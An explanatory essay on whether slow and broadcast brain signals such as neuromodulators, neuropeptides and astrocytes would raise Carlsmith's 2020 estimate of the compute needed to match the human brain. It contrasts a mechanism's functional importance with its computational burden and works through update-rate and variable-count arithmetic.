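# Slow and broadcast signals in the brain: how much they matter and how much computation they need

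## What brain compute estimates count and what they leave out

The most familiar signal in the human brain is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell, or neuron, sends down its output fibre to thousands of synapses, its contact points with other neurons. The spike takes effect there within a few thousandths of a second. Other signals drift as chemicals through the fluid between cells, or build up inside cells, and take seconds or minutes to act. Many of them reach whole groups of cells at once. For decades researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, and most have done so by counting spikes at synapses. Whether including the slow signals would raise those estimates depends on how many calculations per second it takes to imitate them, not on how much the brain relies on them.

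### Why forecasters wanted a figure for the brain

AI forecasters have long used the brain as a benchmark. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both estimated when computer hardware would match the brain, and centred their predictions of human-level machines on that date. Both recognised that such machines would also need the right software, and gave further arguments to address this.

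The number was later used to approach the software problem indirectly. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, which involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about 5 million games. An estimate of the compute needed to run a brain-like system therefore helps in estimating the compute needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra was pursuing this approach at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and Carlsmith, a colleague with a background in philosophy, worked on the compute needed to run such a system. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and stressed how little neuroscientists know about how the brain processes information.

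Carlsmith measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. For scale, in 2020 a V100 graphics chip performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, while the Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost roughly $1 billion. A real machine also needs enough memory and fast links between memory and processor. Carlsmith assumes it has both, so his figures do not by themselves show which actual computers would be sufficient. Using FLOP as the unit implies only that some amount of arithmetic would be enough to reproduce what neurons achieve, not that neurons do arithmetic.

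"Enough" here means a sufficient amount, which may be more than the minimum. In his shorter account of the project, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the task to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to look at. Counting its bricks shows how many are sufficient, but a better engineer might need fewer.

### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the brain's compute. One starts with the compute machines need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales up to the whole. Another uses the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on computation, and a third uses how much information the brain's parts can pass to each other. He relies most on the fourth, the mechanistic method, which is also the one that matters for slow signals. It adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail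 to reproduce its task performance. Task performance here means giving the right outputs for given inputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The method doesn't address whether the model would be conscious.

The difficulty is deciding how much detail is enough. A simulation that followed every molecule would need an absurd amount of computing (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put it at 10⁴³ FLOP/s in 2008), and presumably most of that detail makes no difference to what a person can do. Carlsmith therefore looks at signals between cells. A process inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing what that cell sends to other cells. A model that gets every cell's outgoing signals right can skip or summarise the rest of its biology. This gives a sum with three terms:

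Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms

Standard neuron signaling covers spikes, the synapses they pass through, and whatever determines when a neuron fires. Learning covers lasting changes, mainly in the strength of synapses. The last term covers everything else, including most of the slow signals. But some slow chemicals help control learning, so part of the computation they need may already be counted under learning.

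### The baseline, step by step

The basic event Carlsmith counts is a "spike through synapse". When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, and the spike travels along its output fibre, the axon. At each synapse, the spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, which can trigger the release of a chemical, the neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap, binds to receptors on the next neuron, and slightly raises or lowers that neuron's voltage.

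The number of these events per second depends on how many synapses the brain has and how often each receives a spike. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and most published counts of the total fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Rates of 10 or even 100 per second are common in the older literature, but he uses lower ones mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 estimate by Peter Lennie of 0.16 spikes per second for the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the true average were nearer 10, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

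Next comes the cost of each event. At its simplest, a spike through synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a model can capture this with one addition, so one FLOP. A more careful model would follow the way the synapse's effect swells and fades over some 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith allows up to 100, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for complications nobody has identified. The two ends of the range are then:

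- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This estimate covers only synapses. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes anywhere from 100 FLOP/s per neuron, for a very crude rule applied every 10 milliseconds, to about a million, for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, that is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse, which again gives a maximum of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Strictly, the three ranges should be added, but a factor of three is small compared with a spread of four orders of magnitude, and he leaves the overall estimate at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

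Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and then noticed how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. He calls the choice of "low" and "high" neither principled nor fully independent, so the agreement between the three ranges should not be taken as confirmation. Weighing this range with his other methods, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

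### Counting events instead of time steps

The synapse budget counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and this choice does more than any other to keep the result low. Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and recalculate every variable at every step, whether or not anything has happened. With steps of one millisecond, each synapse is updated 1,000 times per second, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate equals the high end of the event-based range.

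This is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as one FLOP per spike would give, for the same synapses doing the same work. Nearly all the extra operations are for synapses where no spike has arrived. Carlsmith calls leaving them out the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Ordinary computer chips do perform these wasted operations, repeatedly multiplying by zero, but he regards that as an engineering problem rather than a fact about what the brain's tasks require.

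One model can use both ways of counting. Carlsmith cites a large 2009 simulation of the cortex that updated its neurons at every time step and its synapses only when spikes arrived, and his own baseline does much the same. Because the baseline counts firing decisions at every time step, 10¹¹ neurons need as much computation as a thousand or more times as many synapses.

The assumption is safe as long as nothing relevant changes at a synapse between spikes. That is less clear for slow signals, because the concentration of a chemical around a synapse rises and falls continuously. No single event marks each change, so whoever builds the model has to decide how often to recalculate the concentration. A slow variable that needed updating every millisecond at every synapse would take as much computation as a fast one.

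### The signals outside the count

Much of the difference between fast and slow signals depends on the receptor, the protein on the receiving cell that a signaling chemical binds to. An ionotropic receptor is itself a channel through the cell membrane. When the chemical binds, the channel opens, charged particles flow through and the voltage changes. The response typically lasts a few milliseconds, according to Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) in *Neurotransmitter Receptors and Their Effects*. A metabotropic receptor has no channel of its own and instead starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell that open or close other channels. This takes seconds to minutes, according to the textbook chapter *Communication at Synapses*. The reactions can also alter other proteins in the cell, so their effects go beyond a brief change in voltage.

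Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, norepinephrine and serotonin, are chemicals that neurons release and that change how groups of cells respond to their other inputs. They mostly work through metabotropic receptors. Most of the neurons that release norepinephrine or serotonin sit in a few small clusters, and their axons run throughout the brain. The chemical is released from swellings along the axon that usually have no synapse opposite them, and it spreads to any suitable receptors within reach. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) contrasts this with synapses, where the chemical travels tens of nanometres, the signal takes about a millisecond and only two cells are involved. In one part of the cortex, the average distance from a serotonin swelling to a receptor is about 8 micrometres, more than a hundred times as far. *Impact of distinct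 neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali, 2025) puts fast synaptic release at less than a few milliseconds and neuromodulation at seconds to minutes or more, though some neuromodulators can act within tens of milliseconds.

Neuropeptides are larger molecules, short chains of amino acids, and there are more than 100 kinds. Most neurons that release them also release an ordinary fast neurotransmitter. A neuron makes peptides in its cell body, ships them down the axon in large packets, and generally releases them only under strong stimulation. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* (2026) explains that their size slows their spread and that enzymes break them down slowly, whereas neurons quickly reabsorb ordinary neurotransmitters. According to *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system* (2026), neuropeptides can travel tens to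 hundreds of micrometres, so they can affect groups of neurons well beyond the nearest synapse.

Some neurons that promote hunger release both a fast signal, the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA, and a slow one, the neuropeptide NPY. The inhibition from GABA closely follows the stimulation of these neurons and stops when it stops. *Competition between stochastic neuropeptide signals calibrates the rate of satiation* (2023) reports that after a series of stimulations lasting 98 seconds, the level of a messenger molecule inside the receiving neurons stayed low for many minutes, consistent with the action of NPY. A model that included only the fast signal would leave out this longer effect on the receiving neurons.

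The remaining slow signal comes from astrocytes, star-shaped cells that are part of the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Their fine branches wrap around synapses and blood vessels, and they have receptors for many of the chemicals that neurons release. When these receptors respond, the calcium level inside the astrocyte rises, and the cell may release chemicals that act back on neurons. Calcium changes can also pass from one astrocyte to the next as a wave. Carlsmith cites local calcium responses about 120 milliseconds after nearby neuronal activity, but the better-known whole-cell responses last seconds or tens of seconds.

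Carlsmith's last term also covers other mechanisms, including electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells in a fraction of a millisecond and so can't be left out for being slow. Slowness could at least be offered as a reason to leave out neuromodulators, neuropeptides and astrocytes. He accepts that the brain's chemical signals are "very clearly involved in task performance" and that glia probably play some role. He asks whether these mechanisms meaningfully increase a budget that already covers standard neuron signaling and learning, "not whether these mechanisms matter", and his best guess is that they don't meaningfully increase it. He credits Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, with emphasizing this distinction. The standard is demanding for any slow signal, since one that took a trillion FLOP/s to model would add a tenth to the bottom of his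 range and a thousandth of one percent to the top.

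## The difference between functional importance and computational burden

Amodei emphasised the distinction between a mechanism's functional importance and its computational burden. Functional importance is how much task performance suffers when someone removes the mechanism or fixes it at a constant value. Computational burden is the extra FLOP/s a model needs to include the mechanism's contribution to task performance. There is no general rule for calculating one from the other.

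### How to test for each

The test for importance is to remove the mechanism, by blocking a receptor with a drug or deleting a term from a model's equations, and see what fails. Failure alone doesn't show that the mechanism processes information. A brain stops working without blood, but on the usual view, as Carlsmith describes it, blood supplies energy, removes waste and regulates temperature. This is why the definition also mentions a constant value. If a model does every task equally well with a variable fixed at its normal level, a machine doesn't need to keep calculating that variable, even if the brain depends on it.

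Researchers can test a mechanism's computational burden by adding it to a model that already covers everything else, in whatever form restores the missing performance with the fewest extra FLOP/s, and counting those FLOP/s. That form may look nothing like the chemistry. If a hormone starts a long chain of reactions in a neuron, but the only effect on the task is to double the neuron's response to its inputs, one multiplication can replace the whole chain. The measured burden also depends on what the model already includes, since a model with a good learning rule may already contain much of what dopamine does. Nobody has yet built a model of the human brain that performs all the brain's tasks, so nobody has run this test on a whole brain, and the existing figures for burden are estimates.

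### All four combinations can occur

Fast transmission at synapses is both important and computationally demanding. Nobody could see or speak without it, and it accounts for up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's estimate.

The growth and loss of connections is probably important but takes little computation. A brain that could never form new synapses would presumably lose much of its ability to learn over months and years. But Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 10¹⁵ human synapses changed at that pace, the brain would make about 4 × 10⁷ changes per second. Even at 10,000 FLOPs per change, they would take 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 4% of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. This assumes that choosing which connections to change takes little computation.

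Moment-to-moment changes in blood flow are probably unimportant and would probably take little computation to model. A few researchers have proposed that these changes help process information, but Carlsmith's impression is that most experts give them no central role. The changes take hundreds of milliseconds and spread over at least a cortical column, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, so a model could represent them with one number per column.

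The remaining case is a mechanism that is unimportant but computationally demanding. By the definition above, a mechanism that contributes nothing to task performance has no burden, however complicated it is, because the model can leave it out. The exact position of every water molecule in a neuron is presumably like this. A mechanism can therefore fit this case only if it contributes a little, in a way that no simpler calculation can reproduce. One candidate is the weak electric field around active neurons, which can influence their neighbours. It shifts a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts short of firing. Such fields have nevertheless altered the timing of spikes in slices of brain tissue. If these shifts improved performance slightly, and only a full calculation of the field could reproduce them, a model would have to divide the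 space between cells into small pieces and keep recalculating the field in each. Carlsmith thinks that could take a lot of computation, although two experts he consulted expected the effect to take little computation to capture because it is so imprecise.

Neuromodulators are clearly important, so the dispute is about how much computation they need. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted interpreted the evidence from one small circuit very differently.

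### Thirty neurons and thirty neuromodulators

The stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs, lobsters and their relatives, controls muscle movements by firing in repeating patterns. It is one of the few circuits where researchers know both the wiring and the function, so they can tell when a change has impaired it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020*, Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, says this is why she still works on such a small system. She thinks someone who doesn't know what a circuit has to do can't judge whether a simplified model of it has lost something fundamental.

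Researchers had a wiring diagram for one of the circuit's two rhythms in 1980, and Marder doesn't consider that rhythm especially hard to model. She and her collaborators have reproduced the ganglion's rhythms with models that treat each neuron as a single electrical compartment. Carlsmith allows a million FLOP/s per neuron for a Hodgkin–Huxley model. At that rate, the circuit's 30 neurons need about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, so one V100 chip could in principle run three million copies of the circuit. Marder is more interested in questions like why the crab has 30 neuromodulators instead of, say, three.

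Different neuromodulators put the circuit into different states, each with its own pattern of activity. Without them, the circuit loses many of these patterns, so they are important by the removal test. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind when Carlsmith consulted him, nevertheless finds the circuit reassuring. He considers the fast computation within any one state fairly understandable, and suggests the whole brain may be like that.

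Marblestone thinks the molecular machinery is there mainly to make the circuit robust. The activity of the relevant genes varies a lot from crab to crab, but within one crab the levels are correlated. This suggests that many different combinations produce a working circuit and that each cell's machinery steers it towards one of them. Carlsmith cites a consistent result from 2004, when Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different settings gave very similar rhythms. If Marblestone is right, adding a neuromodulator to a model takes almost no extra computation, because the model just swaps one set of numbers for another when the chemical arrives and continues with the same arithmetic.

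Marder thinks smooth transitions between states are central to understanding brains, and that most models don't reproduce them. An animal that speeds up from a slow walk and eventually changes gait mustn't fall over or stop breathing on the way. If a modeler replaces a neuron that has eight types of ion channel with a simpler one that has three, the simpler neuron may match the real one within each state, but between states it runs into bifurcations, where a tiny change in a setting makes the behaviour jump. One hypothesis is that neurons have many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap smooths these transitions. Marder also doubts that slow processes can be cleanly separated from fast ones.

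A rough calculation suggests how much computation smooth transitions might need. Suppose each of the 30 neurons has eight types of channel, and each of the 30 chemicals strengthens or weakens every type in proportion to the chemical's concentration. That makes 7,200 separate effects. At one multiplication and one addition each, recalculating them all takes 14,400 FLOPs, and doing so 100 times per second takes about 1.4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, or around 5% of what the neurons themselves need. Real effects surely combine in more complicated ways, but on these assumptions, tracking the chemicals takes little computation even when their levels change gradually.

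The larger computational burden could come from the neuron models. If only detailed models pass smoothly between states, then neuromodulation is a reason to use detail that a model of any single state could do without. For the whole human brain, estimates based on a very crude firing rule and on the Hodgkin–Huxley model span Carlsmith's entire range. So accounting for Marder's point might not put the total far above his range, but it could greatly change where the total falls within it. However, producing a stomach rhythm is much simpler than reading or planning, and Marblestone offers the extension to the whole brain only as a possibility.

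### Counting parts

Another way to get a figure is to skip the burden test and count the parts that seem to matter. The philosopher Paul Thagard did this in response to Kurzweil and Moravec. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), he objected that almost all computational models of the mind ignored the brain's chemistry.

Thagard starts inside the cell, which typically contains around a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Some of them detect chemicals outside the cell, others pass the signal on, and many act as switches that turn on or off when an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. Thagard argues that this is literally computation, and cites a mathematical proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Between cells, hormones let distant glands influence whether a neuron fires, so its behaviour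 doesn't depend only on the neurons that connect to it. Finally, he argues that brain chemistry shapes emotion and that emotion shapes thought. For example, drugs that raise serotonin can relieve depression, and people sort things into categories more flexibly after experimenters put them in a good mood.

Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Thagard instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by a billion proteins per cell. He printed the result as 10¹⁷, but the correct product is 10²⁰. He then supposed that a neuron that releases hormones might influence a million others, multiplied by that million, and arrived at 10²³ calculations per second. The correct product would have given 10²⁶. Carlsmith's survey of published estimates lists Thagard's paper at 10²¹. Thagard concluded that computers were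 much further from the brain's raw power than Kurzweil and Moravec believed.

A bigger problem than the slip is that Thagard's calculation has no rate. Kurzweil's sum includes one, 200 per second, but Thagard multiplies a number of proteins by a number of connections without specifying how often a protein calculates anything. He also gives every protein a million targets, as if each one were a hormone-releasing cell. He acknowledged that treating each protein as a processor might not be legitimate, and that he didn't know how to estimate the number of neurons that hormones reach.

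Thagard's evidence about mood and drugs is good evidence that molecules matter to how the brain functions, but it has little bearing on how much computation is needed to model them. A serotonin drug can relieve depression whether an adequate model needs one number for the serotonin level in a brain region or a separate number for every protein in every cell. Thagard compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and he didn't think every model of the mind had to include molecules. The compute needed likewise depends on how much detail the task requires, which can't be inferred from the number of molecules present.

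Carlsmith makes this objection in general terms: "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes pass through synapses, so counting channel events gives a higher figure than counting spikes. Whichever event they count, anyone making an estimate needs to show how many FLOPs it takes to replace each one, and why a model built from those replacements would perform the brain's tasks.

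He shows what can go wrong with a machine whose capacity is known. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Much of the gap arises because transistors do arithmetic in large groups. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers uses about 3,000 transistors, and one for 32-bit numbers uses more than 20,000. Many other transistors store or move data. Many of these transistors are essential, because the chip would give wrong answers without them, but their number is a very poor guide to how much arithmetic the chip does.

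Simulating a machine part by part can be just as wasteful in practice. Carlsmith describes a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor that ran at about a million clock ticks per second. The simulation ran at about 1,000 ticks per second on a computer that ran at about a billion, so each simulated tick took roughly a million of the computer's ticks.

This objection removes the support for Thagard's figure but doesn't show that the true figure is low. It also applies to Carlsmith's own unit, spikes at synapses. He accepts that counting them might overestimate what the brain's tasks require, as counting transistors does for the V100. It might also underestimate it, because nobody has shown that a model at that level of detail can perform the tasks. The V100's designers can say which level of description matters, but in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor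 Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the brain has any single correct description of that kind. She points out that interactions between proteins are "free" for the brain because they simply happen, while simulating them can take a great deal of computation. A model with only the dynamics that matter for some set of tasks might need little computation, but nobody has a reliable way to identify those dynamics.

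### What a FLOP/s figure leaves out

A mechanism that adds few FLOP/s can still make a brain-like machine harder to build. Carlsmith's figures cover only the arithmetic of running a finished model, not its memory, software or training.

Memory is the easiest of these requirements to quantify. Ten V100s supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. But each V100 holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. If a slow chemical process also left its own record at every synapse, the model might update each record once a minute with a single operation. For 10¹⁴ synapses, these updates would need less than 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 2% of what one V100 supplies, but storing the records at one byte each would take roughly another 3,000 V100s.

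Designers can sometimes trade off memory against computation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store all the connection strengths in a large brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moving data also takes resources. Marblestone points out in Open Philanthropy's notes that the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place, whereas a conventional computer may need many additional operations to find and update a stored value.

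The difficulty of finding the right software is harder to measure. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating every neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one V100 provides. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Marblestone attributes this to the difficulty of finding the right parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the others. Cao gives the example of the single-celled bacterium *E. coli*, whose behaviour modelers had failed to reproduce despite much effort and computing power.

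Neuromodulators make this problem worse even if they take little computation to simulate. In the rough calculation for the crab circuit, the 30 chemicals added about 5% to the arithmetic, but they also added 7,200 numbers that someone would have to measure or fit. Thagard likewise recognised that computing power is useless without a suitable program. In a couple of seconds, his laptop could work out 2 to the power of 100,000 while he could only get to 2 to the power of 5, but the laptop had no program for understanding language.

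In machine learning, developers find most of these numbers by training, and the compute this takes is measured as a total number of FLOP, not a rate. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A slow mechanism could lengthen training, and so increase its total FLOP, without changing the FLOP/s needed to run the model. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs a million practice attempts to learn a task. If each attempt lasts one second, training takes 10²¹ FLOP. If each attempt has to last an hour because a chemical's effect on performance only shows after that long, training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

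Some of the brain's machinery may exist mainly to help it learn, and Marblestone suggests that running what the brain has already learned might take much less compute. A trained model might then not need a neuromodulator that mattered only during learning. This saving wouldn't apply to Carlsmith's estimate, because he counts learning a new task as one of the brain's abilities, so a machine that matches the brain must be able to keep learning.

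## How slowness limits the number of operations

The usual reason for expecting neuromodulators, neuropeptides and astrocytes to need little computation is that they act slowly. A model has to recalculate a neuron's voltage hundreds or thousands of times per second to catch a spike, but it could recalculate a chemical level that drifts over a minute only once every few seconds and lose very little accuracy. The total computation also depends on how many separate levels the model has to track, and that number is enormous for signals that differ from synapse to synapse.

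### The argument and its formula

The argument has two premises. One is that a model can update a slowly changing variable rarely. The other is that the computation a mechanism needs is the product of three factors:

FLOP/s = number of variables × updates per second × FLOPs per update

So if two mechanisms have the same number of variables and need the same arithmetic at each update, the slower one needs less computation. A variable updated every 10 seconds takes a thousandth of the computation of one updated every 10 milliseconds.

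Carlsmith accepts this as a rule of thumb that holds "other things equal", and points out that computers with slower components are less powerful. But he notes that other things might not be equal. Cells might send a slow signal more often, which would raise the number of updates. They might also decide when to send it, or respond to it, in more complicated ways, which would raise the FLOPs per update.

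In his discussions with Open Philanthropy, Marblestone applied the same reasoning to synapses. A synapse's strength might depend on many things, including the surrounding mix of neuromodulators, the synapse's recent spikes and ion concentrations. But if the strength changes slowly, the computation per millisecond is small. He thought a higher total was more likely if synapses make complicated decisions at roughly every spike.

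It is easy to look at only one factor. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, expected the computation for firing decisions to be "in the noise" because the brain has so many fewer neurons than synapses. But Carlsmith's baseline, like many simulations, updates neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike arrives. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, give a formula for the cost of such a simulation:

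Cost per second = (cost of one neuron update × neurons ÷ time step) + (cost of one spike delivery × neurons × firing rate × synapses per neuron)

With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and receives 10,000 spikes per second. A neuron update usually takes more work than a spike delivery, so neuron updates probably account for most of the computation even though there are 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A slow variable in the neuron that needed updating only once per second would be updated 10,000 times less often than the voltage.

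### Why a slow signal needs few samples

The sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, supports the first premise. Any signal is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. If the fastest wave completes B cycles per second, measuring the signal slightly more than 2B times per second is enough to determine its value at every moment. For example, if the fastest wave in a dopamine level takes 10 seconds per cycle, measuring slightly more often than every five seconds is enough. Measuring every millisecond would produce about 5,000 times as many numbers but no more information.

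Real chemical signals don't have such a sharp limit, because a level can jump suddenly and then fade. The error from infrequent updates is still small if the fading is slow. If a level falls by about 63% every 10 seconds and a model recalculates it once per second, the error reaches almost 10% when the model holds the level constant between updates, but stays below 0.5% when it extends the current trend in a straight line. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who doubts that a neuron, given its noise, can use quantities like its voltage or internal calcium level to better than about one part in 100. Updating the straight-line model more often would therefore add precision that the cell couldn't use.

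However, the theorem is about how many numbers it takes to describe a signal. Computing those numbers can take more operations, because a slow variable may depend on fast inputs. For example, a messenger molecule that builds up over a minute may be responding to thousands of separate spikes. If each spike adds the same amount, a model can count the spikes and add the total once per second. But if the result depends on the exact timing of the spikes, as it does for some forms of learning, the model may have to do some arithmetic at every spike.

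### Different time steps in one simulation

Multirate simulation takes advantage of slowness by giving each part of a model its own time step. Brocke, Djurfeldt and colleagues (2017), in *Multirate method for co-simulation of electrical-chemical systems in multiscale modeling*, tested it on a model of a single neuron. The electrical part covered the cell body, 15 segments of a dendrite (one of the neuron's input branches) and one spine, and it responded within about a microsecond. The chemical part was a chain of reactions inside the spine that took tens of seconds to respond. Electrical activity let in calcium, which drove the reactions, and the reactions changed how many potassium channels were active.

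When the electrical and chemical parts used the same time steps, the simulation took about 90,500 steps at the loosest error limit the researchers tried. With separate time steps, the electrical part still took about that many, but the chemical part took about 23,700. The program evaluated the model's equations 1.5 times less often and ran 3.4 times faster. At the strictest limit, it ran 2.7 times faster.

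This is a modest saving for a chemical pathway that responds millions of times more slowly than the voltage. One reason is that the electrical part still needed all its steps, so leaving out the chemical part entirely would only have halved the number of evaluations. The chemical part also took far more steps than its response time suggests, since the simulation covered only a few seconds of activity. Brocke and colleagues tied its step size to the errors in both parts, with error limits ranging from one part in 100,000 to one part in 10 million. They acknowledge that such precision may be unnecessary when so much about the real system is uncertain. At Koch's precision of one part in 100, the chemical part could presumably have taken much longer steps.

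Accuracy also depended on which signal passed between the two parts. When the signal was the flow of calcium into the spine, which changes within microseconds, using separate time steps made the method less accurate. Halving the step size only halved the error, instead of cutting it to a quarter. Sending the calcium concentration, which changes over milliseconds, restored the accuracy of the chemical part. A slow process can therefore need frequent updates if its input changes quickly.

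Another way to reduce computation is to run the two parts separately and exchange values only when an event affects both. In *Integration of Biochemical and Electrical Signaling*, Mattioni and Le Novère (2013) used this method to model a neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and report that it reduced computing time.

### Six times that go by the name of timescale

A signal can be slow in several senses. Carlsmith distinguishes six lengths of time, which have very different implications for how often a model must update a variable.

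| Length of time | Bearing on the update rate |
|---|---|
| How long it takes to trigger the signal | Limits how often the signal can start, but the model may still have to add up the inputs that trigger it |
| How long the signal takes to reach its target | None by itself |
| How long it takes to have an effect after arriving | Allows rare updates if the effect builds up gradually, but not if it starts late and then changes quickly |
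| How long passes between signals | Allows one update per signal if the variable changes predictably in between |
| How long the effect can last | Little, because a new signal may overwrite the effect sooner |
| How long the effect does last in a living brain | Allows rare updates if the effect stays steady or fades smoothly |

A longer travel time makes signals arrive later but doesn't reduce how many arrive per second. Brette and colleagues make this point about spikes in a simulation. The program stores each spike when a neuron sends it and retrieves it when it is due, so each spike takes one storage and one retrieval, however long the delay. Longer delays need more memory, because more spikes are in transit at once, but they don't reduce the arithmetic.

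When a chemical spreads by diffusion, slow arrival is good evidence that the target needs few updates, but only because the signal blurs on the way. The molecules released in a brief pulse take different routes and arrive at different times, so a pulse that takes several seconds to reach its target also spreads out over several seconds. By then, any faster variation in the original signal has largely disappeared.

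A long-lasting effect can also begin instantly. A synapse might change strength within a second and be able to hold the change for a year, but if new activity changes it again every second, a model has to update it every second. So when Carlsmith discusses learning, he looks at how long changes last in a living brain. For other signaling mechanisms, he says he will generally focus on how long it takes to trigger a signal, for the signal to reach its target, and for it to have an effect. These are all delays, and only the last is at all directly related to the update rate. He considers the frequency of signals separately, and it is often more informative than the delays.

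### One variable per cell or one per synapse

The formula's other large factor is the number of variables. The following figures are an illustration and don't describe any particular mechanism. Suppose first that each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons has one slow variable, such as the level of a messenger molecule, and that each update takes 100 FLOPs. Then suppose that each synapse has its own slow variable, with a simpler update that takes only 10 FLOPs. Both variables need one update per second:

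- One per cell: 10¹¹ variables × 1 update per second × 100 FLOPs = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- One per synapse: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ variables × 1 update per second × 10 FLOPs = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The variable at each synapse takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, even though it is no faster and each update is simpler. For any given number of synapses, it also takes 10 to 100 times as much as the simplest version of Carlsmith's baseline, which allows one FLOP per spike through a synapse.

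Spikes act within milliseconds, but Carlsmith's baseline counts how often they arrive, and the average synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 per second, or one every 1 to 10 seconds. A model that updates a slow variable every second therefore does so at least as often as spikes arrive. For the 10-FLOP updates to take only as much compute as the baseline of one FLOP per spike, the model would have to update each synapse once every 10 to 100 seconds. For them to take 1% as much, the interval would have to be between 17 minutes and almost three hours.

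Slowness makes a much bigger difference in a simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond. Such a simulation makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, so at one FLOP each, the slow variable would add only 1%. Carlsmith counts spikes instead, which removes most of this advantage for slow processes at synapses.

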